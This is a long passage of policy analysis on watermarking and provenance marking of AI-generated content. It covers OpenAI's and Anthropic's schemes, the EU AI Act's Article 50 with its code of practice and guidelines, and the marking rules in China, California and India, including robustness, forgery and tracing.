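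OpenAI began attaching C2PA notes to images in 2024. On 19 May 2026 it added Google's SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API (through which other companies' software uses its models). OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that it uses both because the note carries more information but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. The same day OpenAI previewed a public tool that checks an image for either mark. At launch the tool covered only OpenAI's own content, and its results are inconclusive when it finds neither mark. On 31 July OpenAI extended the watermark and the tool to audio and let other companies' software query the tool.

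Text watermarking came later. OpenAI withdrew a detector of AI writing style in 2023 because it was too inaccurate, and Information Age says the company reportedly held back a text watermark because people could get around it. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) still described OpenAI's watermarking as mainly for images and audio.

On 5 October OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) explains that it applies to eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and that API customers anywhere can opt in. Rijo reported the next day that marking in the EU would start within weeks. Researchers get access to the text detector first. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with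 significant limitations. The company therefore has a public checker for images and audio and a restricted one for text, the same distinction the code makes.

Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. In mid-August 2026 it promised a detection service "soon", and that service is now in private preview. It accepts applications from regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups, and selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. Anyone can use a separate free checker for the signed notes in Claude's files.

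The law's transition period for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission. Anthropic's current list of marked models goes back to Claude Opus 3. On six of the older models, the text watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, so a negative result for text from those models is even weaker evidence than usual.

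### The deadline of 2 February 2027

When the code appeared in June 2026, signed metadata was the only kind of mark with established standards for interoperability, meaning that people can detect AI content whichever company marked it. The code therefore introduces the duty in stages. From the start, signatories must follow the metadata standards and publish instructions for using their other detectors. By 2 February 2027, they must also connect their watermark detectors in at least one of these ways:

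- a publicly available industry standard for sending queries and interpreting results
- a publicly readable signpost or similar mechanism
- a consortium detector that any other signatory can join, including small companies
- another solution that achieves comparable interoperability

Whatever signatories choose must not weaken the existing watermarks and must include safeguards against misuse. They must also adopt better standards as these emerge, where this is technically feasible and necessary for their systems.

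Letting each company choose its own method makes the deadline easier to meet but may leave people who check content with several partial systems. If some providers use signposts, others a query standard and the rest a consortium, a checking program has to support all three. The code partly addresses this. It requires a consortium's detector to work with other detectors, and it says programs that use the query standard should avoid sending requests to every provider when a signpost already gives the answer.

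The deadline also doesn't widen access to the restricted text detectors. A program may send a text to the right detector and still get no result, because the provider serves only verified experts. Unless providers accept one another's vetting, a fact-checker will have to apply to each of them. A query standard for text therefore needs a way to prove that the person asking has permission.

C2PA already gives every checker a common way to read signed notes. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* guidance offers customers its public website and an interface for automated checks, and Anthropic is building an interface for text detection. A common query standard could connect these services. Several companies use SynthID, which reduces the number of different methods, but they still don't share a detector, since OpenAI's tool looks for SynthID marks that originate from OpenAI. In May, OpenAI said it aimed to support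 cross-industry work on verification in the following months. IPTC expects the code's access rules to let third parties build automatic checkers that work even on images stripped of their metadata.

### How coordination tightens from level 1 to level 3

At level 1, where the mark only has to be detectable after ordinary handling, providers mainly need to agree on how to send a query and what a result means. One positive result is enough to label a post. A durable signpost could serve as the required mark, because a forged one would only cause a wrong label. Providers also need to agree on a joint limit for false alarms, because one provider's loose threshold can make the combined result unreliable.

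At level 2, when a mark has to serve as evidence of which provider's system made the content, the result must be reliable even if a provider or verifier has a reason to lie. This rules out a shared key. A consortium would have to keep each member's key in a separate sealed detector. Verifiers would have to pass on each provider's signed result unchanged, so that a court could see what each company had found. They would also need a common list of valid and withdrawn keys with dates, because a verifier that didn't know a key had leaked would keep attributing forgeries to the key's owner. Someone other than the provider would also need to be able to confirm a negative result, using either a sealed detector or a zero-knowledge proof.

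Providers would also need a rule for content with two watermarks. If Claude writes a text and ChatGPT rewords it, both watermarks may survive, and both detections would be correct. A joint report would have to show that both companies' systems were involved without naming either as the author.

Level 3 adds tracing to an account or a single generation. At this level, providers should coordinate their procedures but keep their customer data separate. A verifier could use the ordinary marks to identify the provider, and only that provider would search its accounts, under the court procedure described earlier. Searching every provider's customers at once would be less accurate, so it would require longer texts. With twenty providers and a billion accounts each, the length needed in the worked example rises from 1,320 words to about 1,480. A common account number for all AI services would be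 worse still, because anyone who obtained the registers could piece together one person's use of every service.

The companies would still need a common form for court-approved requests, a common standard for the evidence they return, and an agreement on who informs the person they identify. For the text with two marks, the traces could lead to two people, one who asked Claude to write it and one who asked ChatGPT to reword it. The providers can supply both names, but no one can tell from the marks which of them published the text.

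## What European Union law requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to put a machine-readable mark in what their systems generate and to make sure that people can detect it, so a mark without a detector does not comply. EU law requires none of the tracing arrangements described above. The Act says little more about marking, and most of the detail comes from two documents from the summer of 2026: the code of practice, which independent experts drafted and companies may sign, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Neither is binding law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

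### Who has to mark what

Under the guidelines, a provider is anyone who offers an AI system in the EU under their own name, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it. A foreign company that doesn't offer its system in the EU can still fall under the Act if people use the output there, unless that use is incidental or unforeseeable. Article 50 applies to open-source systems but not to an open-source model on its own, because the model is only a component of a system. Anyone who builds an image generator around such a model and offers it to the public becomes the generator's provider.

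The same applies to a business that builds on another company's model. If a travel agency offers a brochure-writing tool under its own name and runs it on an OpenAI model, the agency is the tool's provider. It may rely on OpenAI's text watermark, but it remains responsible for showing that the mark complies. It would also have to switch the watermark on, since OpenAI leaves that choice to its API customers.

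The duty covers sound, images, video and text, including content that mixes human and AI work. A video with a soundtrack needs a mark in both the picture and the sound. Source code doesn't count as text, even with comments in plain English. The disagreement between Anthropic and Aaronson about how well code can carry a watermark therefore matters little under EU law. The guidelines also exclude single words, image captions, a model's intermediate reasoning and messages that only machines read. A film studio has to mark its final output but not its drafts.

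Narrower exemptions cover police systems that the law authorises and technical documents that stay inside a company. They also cover live content, such as video games, if marking isn't feasible and players know that AI is generating what they see.

### Four qualities, as far as feasible

The provider's methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The guidelines define these four terms, and the European Commission's code sets out how signatories should show that they meet the requirements.

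| Quality | Meaning | What signatories do |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can detect the mark and so recognise AI content | Assess whether users can get and understand a result |
| Reliable | The detector tells the provider's output from other content under normal conditions | Measure error rates on content of varied length and kind |
| Robust | The detector still does so after ordinary changes and attacks | Measure the same error rates after such changes |
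| Interoperable | Marks and detectors work across different providers | Follow metadata standards now and connect watermark detectors by February 2027 |

The test of feasibility is objective, so a lack of engineers does not excuse a small company. The cost of a method does count, especially where the method would add little protection. Providers must match the "state of the art", which means what the field accepts as good practice and excludes experimental research. They therefore probably do not have to adopt Tripwire-WM, the defence against forged image watermarks published in November, yet, however good its results. Providers must keep up as accepted practice improves, so a method that complies in 2026 may not comply in 2028.

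Under the feasibility clause, providers can comply even if every text watermark can be removed, contrary to a common objection. The Act requires what is feasible for each type of content, and text is the hardest type. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, Edwards (2026) concluded that Anthropic probably doesn't breach Article 50 by using a watermark that a removal tool can defeat.

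### When AI only edits

Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, or of changes that leave the substance and meaning of the input largely unchanged. The guidelines exempt spellchecking, minor stylistic polishing, red-eye removal and small crops, along with some changes that look less minor, such as colouring a black-and-white photo. Providers must mark summaries, face replacements, pictures whose meaning changes because people were added or removed, and paraphrases that change the style, structure and meaning of a text.

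This line is hard for a text generator to follow. If a user asks a chatbot to "improve this paragraph", it may lightly polish the text or rewrite it completely, and the software chooses the watermarked words before anyone can compare the result with the original. The simplest policy is to mark everything. Some writers object that a mark on text they mostly wrote themselves could ruin their reputation. Edwards replies that the exception means providers don't have to mark such text, but they still may. The practical harm is also small when the AI only corrects mistakes, because proofread text carries little of the watermark.

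A larger problem is that the exemption includes translation. It seems sensible that a newspaper doesn't need a mark when it translates a reporter's article with AI. But if a chatbot wrote the original, translation usually destroys the watermark, and the provider of the translation system can argue that it has no duty to add a new one. Polishing the text with a second model can have the same effect. An AI-written text can therefore lose its mark even though both providers have followed the guidelines.

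### Two layers, and the cases where one is enough

Signatories of the code must mark images, sound, video and text inside a file such as a PDF with both signed metadata and a watermark, because the drafters judged that no single method yet has all four qualities. The metadata must record whether AI generated or altered the content.

Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer on a web page, needs only the watermark because it has no file to hold a note. A system sealed inside a product needs only the signed note if its output can't leave the product. The guidelines give the example of a car's navigation system. A provider may also use a single method of its own if it can show the authorities that the method performs at least as well as the watermark and signed note together. It should show this with recognised benchmarks, but none exist yet, so its own documented tests are enough for now.

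Text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, needs no watermark. According to the code, current methods reach "at least a basic level of reliability" at 200 tokens, and the drafters expect the limit to fall as methods improve. OpenAI's detector misses about one in five unedited passages of that length.

The exemption applies only to the watermark, so a short letter exported as a PDF still needs a signed note. A short chat answer that somebody copies into an email carries neither a watermark nor a note. Many product reviews and social media posts are shorter than 150 words, so a fraudster could publish thousands of unmarked AI-written reviews and the provider would still comply with the code.

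Fingerprinting and logging are optional, and neither is sufficient without the other layers. The first draft of the code included them "where necessary", according to CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content*. A signatory that does log may record only outputs, must give users control over what it logs and how long it keeps the data, and must delete the log once it has served its purpose. The code explicitly does not commit providers to logging prompts in general. These limits protect privacy, but they make logs a poor tool against deliberate deception, since a scammer would presumably use the user controls to keep messages out of the log. They also leave text dependent on watermarks, which Puccetti rated less robust to edits than logging.

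The public can mostly use the detectors for free, under the conditions in the previous section. Where technically feasible, a detector must also show the user which kind of mark it found. This matters because a signed note is stronger evidence than a watermark.

The Act requires that people receive the information by their "first exposure" to the content. For machine-readable marks, the European Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when someone decides to verify the content, so nobody has to warn a reader who doesn't think to check.

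Article 50(4) places a separate duty on deployers to add labels that people can see. They must disclose deep fakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The code offers a free EU icon built around the letters "AI", and audio-only deep fakes normally need a short spoken notice at the start. Art and satire need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. People acting privately have no labelling duty, for example when they put a deep fake on a family Christmas card, but the provider of the software must still mark the content.

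### Who may remove a mark

Most of the code's measure on "non-removal of markings" concerns metadata. If a user uploads a photo with a signed note and asks an AI system to retouch it, the signatory must try to keep the note, changing it only where necessary to keep the information accurate. Signatories must also forbid users, in their terms of service, from deliberately removing or tampering with metadata, but no such rule protects watermarks. There are exceptions for legitimate purposes such as security audits and research, and open-source providers need only mention the matter in their documentation.

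The rest of the measure more broadly bars signatories from selling or promoting tools whose purpose is to get around machine-readable marks of any kind. An ordinary chatbot can erase another company's watermark by paraphrasing the text, just as effectively as a dedicated tool, but the ban hardly affects chatbots because they exist to do many other things.

The code doesn't bind outsiders. Soon after Anthropic announced its watermark, the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool meant to remove it from Claude's text. Edwards, a law professor, says this doesn't breach the AI Act, because the marking duties apply to providers and Meyer isn't one. But Anthropic's consumer terms forbid users to bypass its "protective measures". A court could read that as covering the watermark, so Anthropic might close an offender's account or sue for breach of contract, though Edwards doubts it would want the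 bad publicity. She also thinks that making such a tool probably isn't illegal hacking, since every text editor strips metadata. Someone who removes a mark to deceive customers is in a weaker position, because consumer protection authorities could treat the use of a removal tool as evidence of intent.

Article 50 does not require platforms to preserve marks in content that other people upload, though the guidelines strongly encourage them to do so. Signed notes are most vulnerable at this stage. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may require more of the largest platforms, which must reduce the risks that deceptive content poses to elections and public debate.

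### What the mark has to survive

The European Commission's code is much more specific than the Act about robustness. Under the code, a mark should survive ordinary changes such as compression, added noise, screenshots, cropping, rotation and changes to a recording's speed. For text, these changes include swapping words for synonyms, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. A mark should also survive printing and scanning, or somebody filming a screen.

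Two of these, paraphrasing and faster playback, defeated the detectors almost completely in the larger test by Nemecek and colleagues. A provider with similar results would not necessarily be breaking the law, since the code and the Act both call only for what is feasible. A text provider can reasonably argue that no established watermark survives a thorough paraphrase. An audio provider would find its results harder to justify, because a detector could check the recording for the mark at several playback speeds.

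The code lists the changes but doesn't specify their strength, so a provider could report excellent results after testing a 2% change in speed that nobody would hear.

Signatories must also assess deliberate attacks, including removal, regeneration and copying. They choose which attacks to consider, based on what is plausible for their type of content and how people use it. This is sensible in principle, since a threat to a voice generator may be irrelevant to a chatbot, but it also lets companies decide how hard their own tests are. Outside experts may take part, but the code doesn't require it.

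### Where forgery comes in

Nobody can rely on a mark that anyone can fake, but both documents use "reliable" in a narrower sense. In the guidelines, reliability concerns accuracy "in nominal conditions". The code measures it by error rates on unaltered content, which, as explained earlier, don't capture forgery.

The code covers forgery under robustness. Its list of attacks includes copying a mark, and signatories must measure whether their detectors can tell that someone has tampered with a mark "to misrepresent the origin of the content". They are told to use the same performance measures as for reliability, but these measure forgery resistance only if the signatory includes forgeries in the test. For example, a signatory could copy its watermark onto 1,000 genuine photographs and count how many the detector accepts. The code doesn't explicitly require forgeries in the test or set a limit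 on how many the detector may accept.

The requirements apply to a signatory's methods in combination. For a picture, the signed note can therefore provide resistance to forgery while the watermark provides durability. The gap described earlier remains, because a forger can delete the note. Free-form text has no note, and the designs that could reveal a change like the one in the medicine leaflet are still being researched. A provider can therefore argue that the state of the art doesn't yet require it to detect such changes.

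### How far back the mark must lead

Article 50(2) requires only that people can recognise content as artificial. The code goes slightly further by requiring each signatory's detector to show whether content came from that signatory's own system, which in practice identifies the provider. The code encourages but does not require signatories to add the names of the company and the system to the metadata, and it allows them to add the model's version number. No provider has to keep a full history of the content.

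The law does not require providers to identify the user. The European Commission reads the marking duty as covering how content was made, not who made it, so in its view providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A photographer who wants credit can still ask for their name to be included in the metadata, and the code recommends keeping the name separate from the AI mark.

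The code requires a time stamp in signed notes, which could narrow the search for the account behind an image more than the drafters perhaps intended. A service that generates a million images a day produces about twelve a second. If the signed note gives the time to the second, and the provider's account records are equally precise, matching the two could reduce the search to about a dozen generations. The code doesn't specify how precise the time stamp must be, and rounding it to the hour would leave more than 40,000 candidates.

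### No pass mark

None of the four qualities has a numerical threshold. Signatories must show "low error rates" and a "high level" of reliability, and the code states that there is no quantitative measure for effectiveness. SynthID-Text recognised 86.6% of unedited passages in the larger test, but a regulator could not tell from the code whether that is good enough.

The drafters left the numbers out because there are no agreed benchmarks, and a figure chosen in June 2026 might soon have been too easy for images but still impossible for text. Until the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, endorses common tests, signatories use their own tests and industry practice. They must test before launch and regularly afterwards, under realistic conditions and, as far as possible, on data they did not use to develop the system.

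Tests that follow these instructions would catch some bad detectors, since realistic conditions arguably include using the provider's actual key. But a provider might leave program code out of its tests because it doesn't have to mark code. Dao and colleagues found that code had the worst false positive rate of any type of text they tested. If the provider left it out, the detector would go on flagging human programmers' work without the provider finding out from its tests.

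### Dates, signatures and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published in the Official Journal on 24 July, gave systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Newer systems had to comply at once. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Content generated before 2 August needs no mark, so an unmarked AI picture may date from before then.

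The code gained legal weight on 8 July, when the Commission issued an opinion that it adequately covers the duties in Article 50. The AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the opinion a day later, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). If the Commission had found the code inadequate, it could have imposed common rules on everyone. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). Its website, last updated on 5 November, offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

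About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026), but fewer have promised to mark AI-generated content. A later count lists 95 signatories for the provider half of the code and 192 for the half on visible labels, with many on both lists. The 95 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also companies that sell marking tools. Neither xAI nor the image generator Midjourney is among the 95.

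The code is voluntary and adds no legal duties to those in the Act. Signing it doesn't prove compliance, but the authorities will mainly check whether a signatory has kept its commitments, and they may reduce a fine if it has tried to keep them. A provider that hasn't signed must show by other means that it complies. The European Commission expects such a provider to compare its methods with the code point by point, and warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its systems.

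National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for most systems. The AI Office enforces them when the same company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. This should cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. Anyone with reason to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €4 million would risk at most €120,000. When setting a fine, the authorities have to consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate.

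Students have little reason to fear Article 50. It places no duty on a student who uses AI for homework, and a paraphrase will usually remove the watermark that the provider had to add. *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek* (Gábor, 2026) announced in the Hungarian press that trickery with AI was over when the transition period ended on 2 December, and asked whether students should be afraid. It is too early to know how strictly the authorities will interpret "technically feasible", and most disputes are likely to be about that phrase.

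### Level 1, with parts of level 2

For images, sound and video, the EU requires level 1, because the mark must survive ordinary handling. A file that still has its signed note also meets much of level 2. The regime as a whole does not meet level 2, because signatories must assess forgery but need not reach any particular result, and nobody outside the company can confirm a negative watermark result.

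Free-form text doesn't fully reach even level 1. Short passages carry no mark, and longer ones often lose theirs when someone rewords them, which is ordinary handling for text.

The requirements could move towards level 2 without a new law. If forgery-resistant watermarks become accepted practice, the existing wording of Article 50 will oblige providers to adopt them where the cost is reasonable. The AI Office must also review the code at least every two years. Level 3 would need a new law, because better technology changes what counts as a robust or reliable mark, but the duty would still be only to reveal that content is artificial, not who asked for it.

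## What China, California and India require

Unlike Article 50, the rules in China, California and India require the mark to contain an identifier, but they do little to stop someone from copying a company's identifier onto content the company didn't make.

### China's visible and hidden labels

China's rules distinguish between labels that people can see and labels that only software reads. Rules from 2022 on "deep synthesis" introduced the distinction, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added detailed requirements. The measures cover text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes, and took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a mandatory national standard.

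Providers must add a label that people can see or hear, such as a caption or a spoken notice, where content could confuse or mislead the public. They must also put a hidden label in the metadata of every AI-generated file. This label records that AI made the content, which provider's service made it, and a number for that item. The standard, *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets a common format for this metadata and detailed rules for the labels people see or hear. On a picture, for example, the lettering's height must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shorter side.

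The measures don't require the hidden label to survive any particular edit. They encourage providers to add a watermark but don't require one. A screenshot therefore removes the only compulsory hidden label, and text copied from a chatbot doesn't carry one.

China relies on duties for nearly everyone who handles the content, rather than on a durable mark. App stores must ask whether an app generates AI content and check its labelling before listing it. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Platforms must look for the hidden label in each upload and add a visible notice. They describe the content as AI-generated if they find the label, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI content if their own detection is the only evidence.

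Users can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, for instance to sell an AI illustration. The provider may agree if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, but it must leave the hidden label in the file and keep logs of the transaction for at least six months.

The measures forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or from supplying tools for doing so. This ban is broader than the one in the EU code, which binds only the companies that signed it. The measures set no fines, so regulators punish breaches under existing laws. Regulators can also order app stores and platforms to remove a service.

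### Ten months of enforcement in China

*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026) examined how regulators, AI companies, platforms and users behaved during nearly ten months under the measures. The companies label their output, but they treat the visible label partly as a commercial matter. ByteDance's short-video service Dramart explains the law to users who choose unlabelled output, while its image and video generator Dreamina sells unlabelled output to paying subscribers. Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance offers abroad, adds no visible label by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

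Unlabelled AI videos still circulate widely. In February 2026, after the regulator first pressed platforms to deal with them, a researcher from the publication ChinaTalk found many on the social network Rednote. In early June, after another campaign had begun, Qian still found many on Rednote and WeChat. Both reports rely on browsing, so they show that labelling is incomplete but not what share of AI videos is unlabelled. The volume of uploads alone makes policing hard. People in China upload more than 130 million videos every day, while one campaign cleared 960,000 items in two months, including content unrelated to AI.

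Like other metadata, the hidden label can easily disappear before a file reaches a platform. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove visible labels, and users have found that some AI companies' "watermark removal" features erase the labels those companies add.

When no mark remains and the user declares nothing, platforms rely on human reviewers and on programs that look for signs of AI style. These programs do badly on real photos that AI has partly edited. According to Qian, commercial detectors scored 91% on fully artificial images but only 55% on such photos.

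The programs also mislabel human work as AI-generated. People who wrote their own posts to a popular template complain that Rednote and the microblogging site Weibo labelled the posts as AI. Digital artists get the notice "may contain AI" so often that some livestream their drawing to prove they did it themselves. Rednote gets more than 9 million posts a day, so a false positive rate of 1% could mean up to 90,000 wrong labels daily.

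When a watermark is easy to remove, platforms depend more on such programs, and some of the harm from their mistakes falls on people who never used AI. These mistakes are not evidence against watermarks. Qian adds that the two kinds of error reinforce each other. Creators who fear a wrong label look for ways to avoid detection, and the tools they find also help people hide AI-generated content.

Platforms also differ in how much AI-related misconduct they want to catch. Rednote reported more than a million cases from January to April, including over 800,000 automated accounts. It has a reason to catch bots, because they threaten the human contact that attracts its users, but a platform that earns its money from traffic may prefer to tolerate them.

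China has no binding standard for how accurately platforms must detect AI content. Qian thinks regulators tolerate some failure and use periodic campaigns to limit it, and suggests that a tolerable error rate is a more realistic goal than perfect detection. That seems reasonable for labelling posts, where errors are easy to correct, but it requires a working complaints procedure for artists whose work is mislabelled.

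### California's law after the September rewrite

California's AI Transparency Act, which began as Senate Bill 942 in 2024, was due to apply from January 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed it to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and device makers. Then, on 30 September, Senate Bill 1000 rewrote much of the act with immediate effect.

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the act now covers any generative AI system that the public can use in California, not only those with more than a million monthly users, and that providers no longer have to offer users a visible label. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels lead people to assume that unlabeled content is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000*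 (2026). Evidence from China supports this concern, since a viewer there who trusted the labels would take many AI videos for real ones.

The hidden mark, which the act calls a latent disclosure, is still compulsory for images, video and audio. Text needs no mark. The bill's text, which CalMatters (2026) publishes, lists what the mark must convey:

- the provider's name
- the name and version of the AI system
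- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

The mark can contain these details or link to a permanent web page that does. The link matters for watermarks because a 256-bit payload holds only 32 characters of ordinary text, which is enough for a reference number but not for all the details.

The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". The original act did not mention tampering. As in the EU, the duty applies only as far as technically feasible. Becker acknowledged that some marking methods cannot yet withstand compression, added noise, a change of file type or forgery.

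The act does not specify which edits a watermark must survive or set a threshold for passing. Nemecek and colleagues consider it normal for a statute to leave such numbers to later rules, as the US Clean Air Act leaves pollution limits to the Environmental Protection Agency. But nobody has written those rules for watermarks yet.

The act defines "minor modifications" to include cropping, resizing, sharpening, colour changes and format conversion. The legislature uses this list only to decide when an AI edit is too small to need a mark, but it would also make a sensible minimum test of whether an existing mark survives.

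The C2PA standard cannot prevent signed metadata from being removed, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out, so metadata alone probably falls short wherever a more durable mark is feasible. A provider would be safer adding a watermark.

### Checking the mark in California, and the fines

Every provider must offer a free public tool that checks images, video and audio for signs that they came from its own system. The tool must accept an uploaded file or a web link, and other companies' software must be able to query it. A provider can limit access to prevent misuse, or send users to a suitable tool that another company runs. The tool may reveal personal information only if the person concerned has expressly agreed.

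From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check content for information about its origin and let users inspect that information. Where technically feasible, they must also avoid knowingly removing it. This ban addresses one way that China's hidden labels are lost. However, it covers only data that follows or works with widely adopted standards, so a platform can ignore a watermark that only one company can read. From the same date, websites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required marks.

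California's Assembly Bill 853 requires new cameras, phones and voice recorders to add a hidden record of the device and the time by default from 2028. A photographer whose picture carries a forged AI mark could use that record as evidence that the picture is real. The record will help only if it is hard to forge, and the bill doesn't explicitly require manufacturers to digitally sign it.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counts one violation a day, a year of non-compliance would cost about $1.8 million. That sum would be minor for a large AI company, but it could ruin one of the small providers the act has covered since September. The state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue.

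The act also covers companies that license an AI system and then disable its marks. A provider that knows a licensee has done this has 72 hours to withdraw the licence or send a notice. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it. The provider doesn't have to monitor its licensees, so it has little reason to look for violations.

### India's identifier rule

India's amendment to its information technology rules took effect on 20 February 2026, ten days after the government issued it, according to KSK's *India's New IT Rules on Synthetic Media* (2026). In August, Singh's *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (2026) still described the amendment's shorter deadlines for removing unlawful content as proposals. But a minister had told parliament the day before that companies already had to meet those deadlines and label AI content, according to IANS's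 *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

The amendment regulates "intermediaries", which include social networks and, here, services that let people create AI content. It covers artificial sound, pictures and video that seem real. It exempts routine editing, translation and teaching materials as long as they don't mislead, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content*.

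In India, some AI content is illegal outright, including intimate images of people who did not consent and false documents. Everything else the amendment covers needs a prominent visible label. An earlier draft required the label to fill 10% of the picture, but the final version sets no size. Where technically feasible, the content also needs permanent metadata or a similar mark with a unique identifier. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* explains that the identifier must lead to the intermediary's "computer resource", meaning the system that made or changed the content, but need not lead to the user.

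The rules forbid intermediaries from letting anyone remove, suppress or modify the label or identifier, according to LawStreet. A platform can comply by keeping the metadata when it processes an upload and by offering no removal feature, but it can't stop users from taking screenshots, which don't preserve the metadata.

Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask users to declare AI content before they publish it, and must check the declarations with automated tools. If a file has lost its mark, the tools can only estimate from the content alone whether it is AI-generated. Indian creators may therefore face the same wrong labels as Chinese creators.

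A platform that breaks India's rules can lose its protection under Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which shields it from liability for what its users post. Losing that protection could cost a large social network far more than California's daily fine, because any unlawful post could lead to a lawsuit against the platform.

In August, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that India's IT ministry might introduce a separate rule requiring intermediaries to follow its guidelines and codes of practice. The ministry could then set more specific technical requirements for identifiers without amending the rules again.

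### Identifiers without protection against forgery

The table compares what the three sets of rules require.

| | China | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes | Images, sound and video | Sound, images and video that look real |
| What the mark identifies | The provider and the item | The provider, the system version, the time and the item | The system that made or changed the content |
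| What it must survive | Nothing specific; a watermark is optional | Removal and tampering, as far as feasible | "Permanent" as far as feasible; no list of edits |
| Protection against forgery | Forging is illegal; technical protection is optional | The mark must be hard to tamper with; there is a narrow rule against reusing downloaded data | No specific technical requirement |
| Tracing to a user | The mark need not name the user | The mark need not name the user | The mark need not name the user |
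| Consequence of a breach | Penalties under other laws, or removal of the service | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Possible loss of protection from liability for users' posts |

Someone with an ordinary metadata editor can copy China's hidden label from an AI picture of a flood into the metadata of a genuine news photo. A platform that finds the label then tells viewers that AI generated the photo. If the police ask the provider about the number in the label, the provider finds its record of the flood picture, and suspicion falls on the customer who generated that picture. The provider can clear the customer if it kept a copy or a fingerprint of the picture, but not if it kept only the number and the account name.

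China's national standard reserves a metadata field where providers can store information that protects the content and the label. A provider could put a digital signature there, as in a C2PA note, and a platform that checked it would detect a label taken from a different picture, but providers don't have to do this. The ban on malicious forgery may deter some people, but it doesn't help a platform tell a forged label from a genuine one.

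California comes closer to requiring protection, since signed metadata in a standard format makes changes detectable. But a forger who copies a watermark intact onto a real photo has arguably not tampered with the watermark, and the marking duty doesn't cover the photo because the provider's system didn't make it. A court might read "tamper with" more broadly, since the act leaves the question open.

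One Californian provision addresses this kind of forgery directly. Platforms may let users download origin data separately from the content, but only in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), which reproduces the law's final text. A forger can still get a genuine mark by generating an image.

India's rules forbid intermediaries from letting people remove or modify an identifier, but the marking provisions do not require any technical defence against adding a false one. Someone who adds a false identifier to deceive people may still break other rules, such as the ban on false electronic records.

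The laws therefore partly skip level 2. The Chinese and Californian identifiers are specific to an item of content, which is a step towards level 3, but neither law makes the mark reliable evidence that the provider's system produced that content. Neither requires full level 3 tracing from the mark alone, because the identifier leads to a person only if the provider can link it to an account. India's identifier only has to lead to a system, so a forged one would mainly harm the company behind that system.

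A forged identifier is most dangerous in China, where the 2022 rules already require providers to verify users' real identities. Tracing is also an official purpose of the labels, according to the regulator's announcement (reproduced on zgm.cn). In California, a provider could issue identifiers without recording who requested the content, so a copied identifier would not necessarily lead to anyone.

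### Selling one AI system in several markets

The California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* reports that the chairs of the working group that drafted the EU's marking rules called those rules aligned with California's. A provider that serves all four markets can meet most of the requirements for images by combining marks. It would attach a signed C2PA note with California's five details and add a watermark that survives a screenshot and leads back to the note. For China, it would also add the national metadata fields. It would add a visible label for India, and for China where confusion is likely.

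The provider needs both kinds of metadata because Chinese and Californian platforms look for different things. Chinese platforms check for the Chinese fields and may not recognise a C2PA note as the required label. Californian platforms have to read a format only if it follows or works with widely adopted standards, and it is unclear whether China's national format qualifies.

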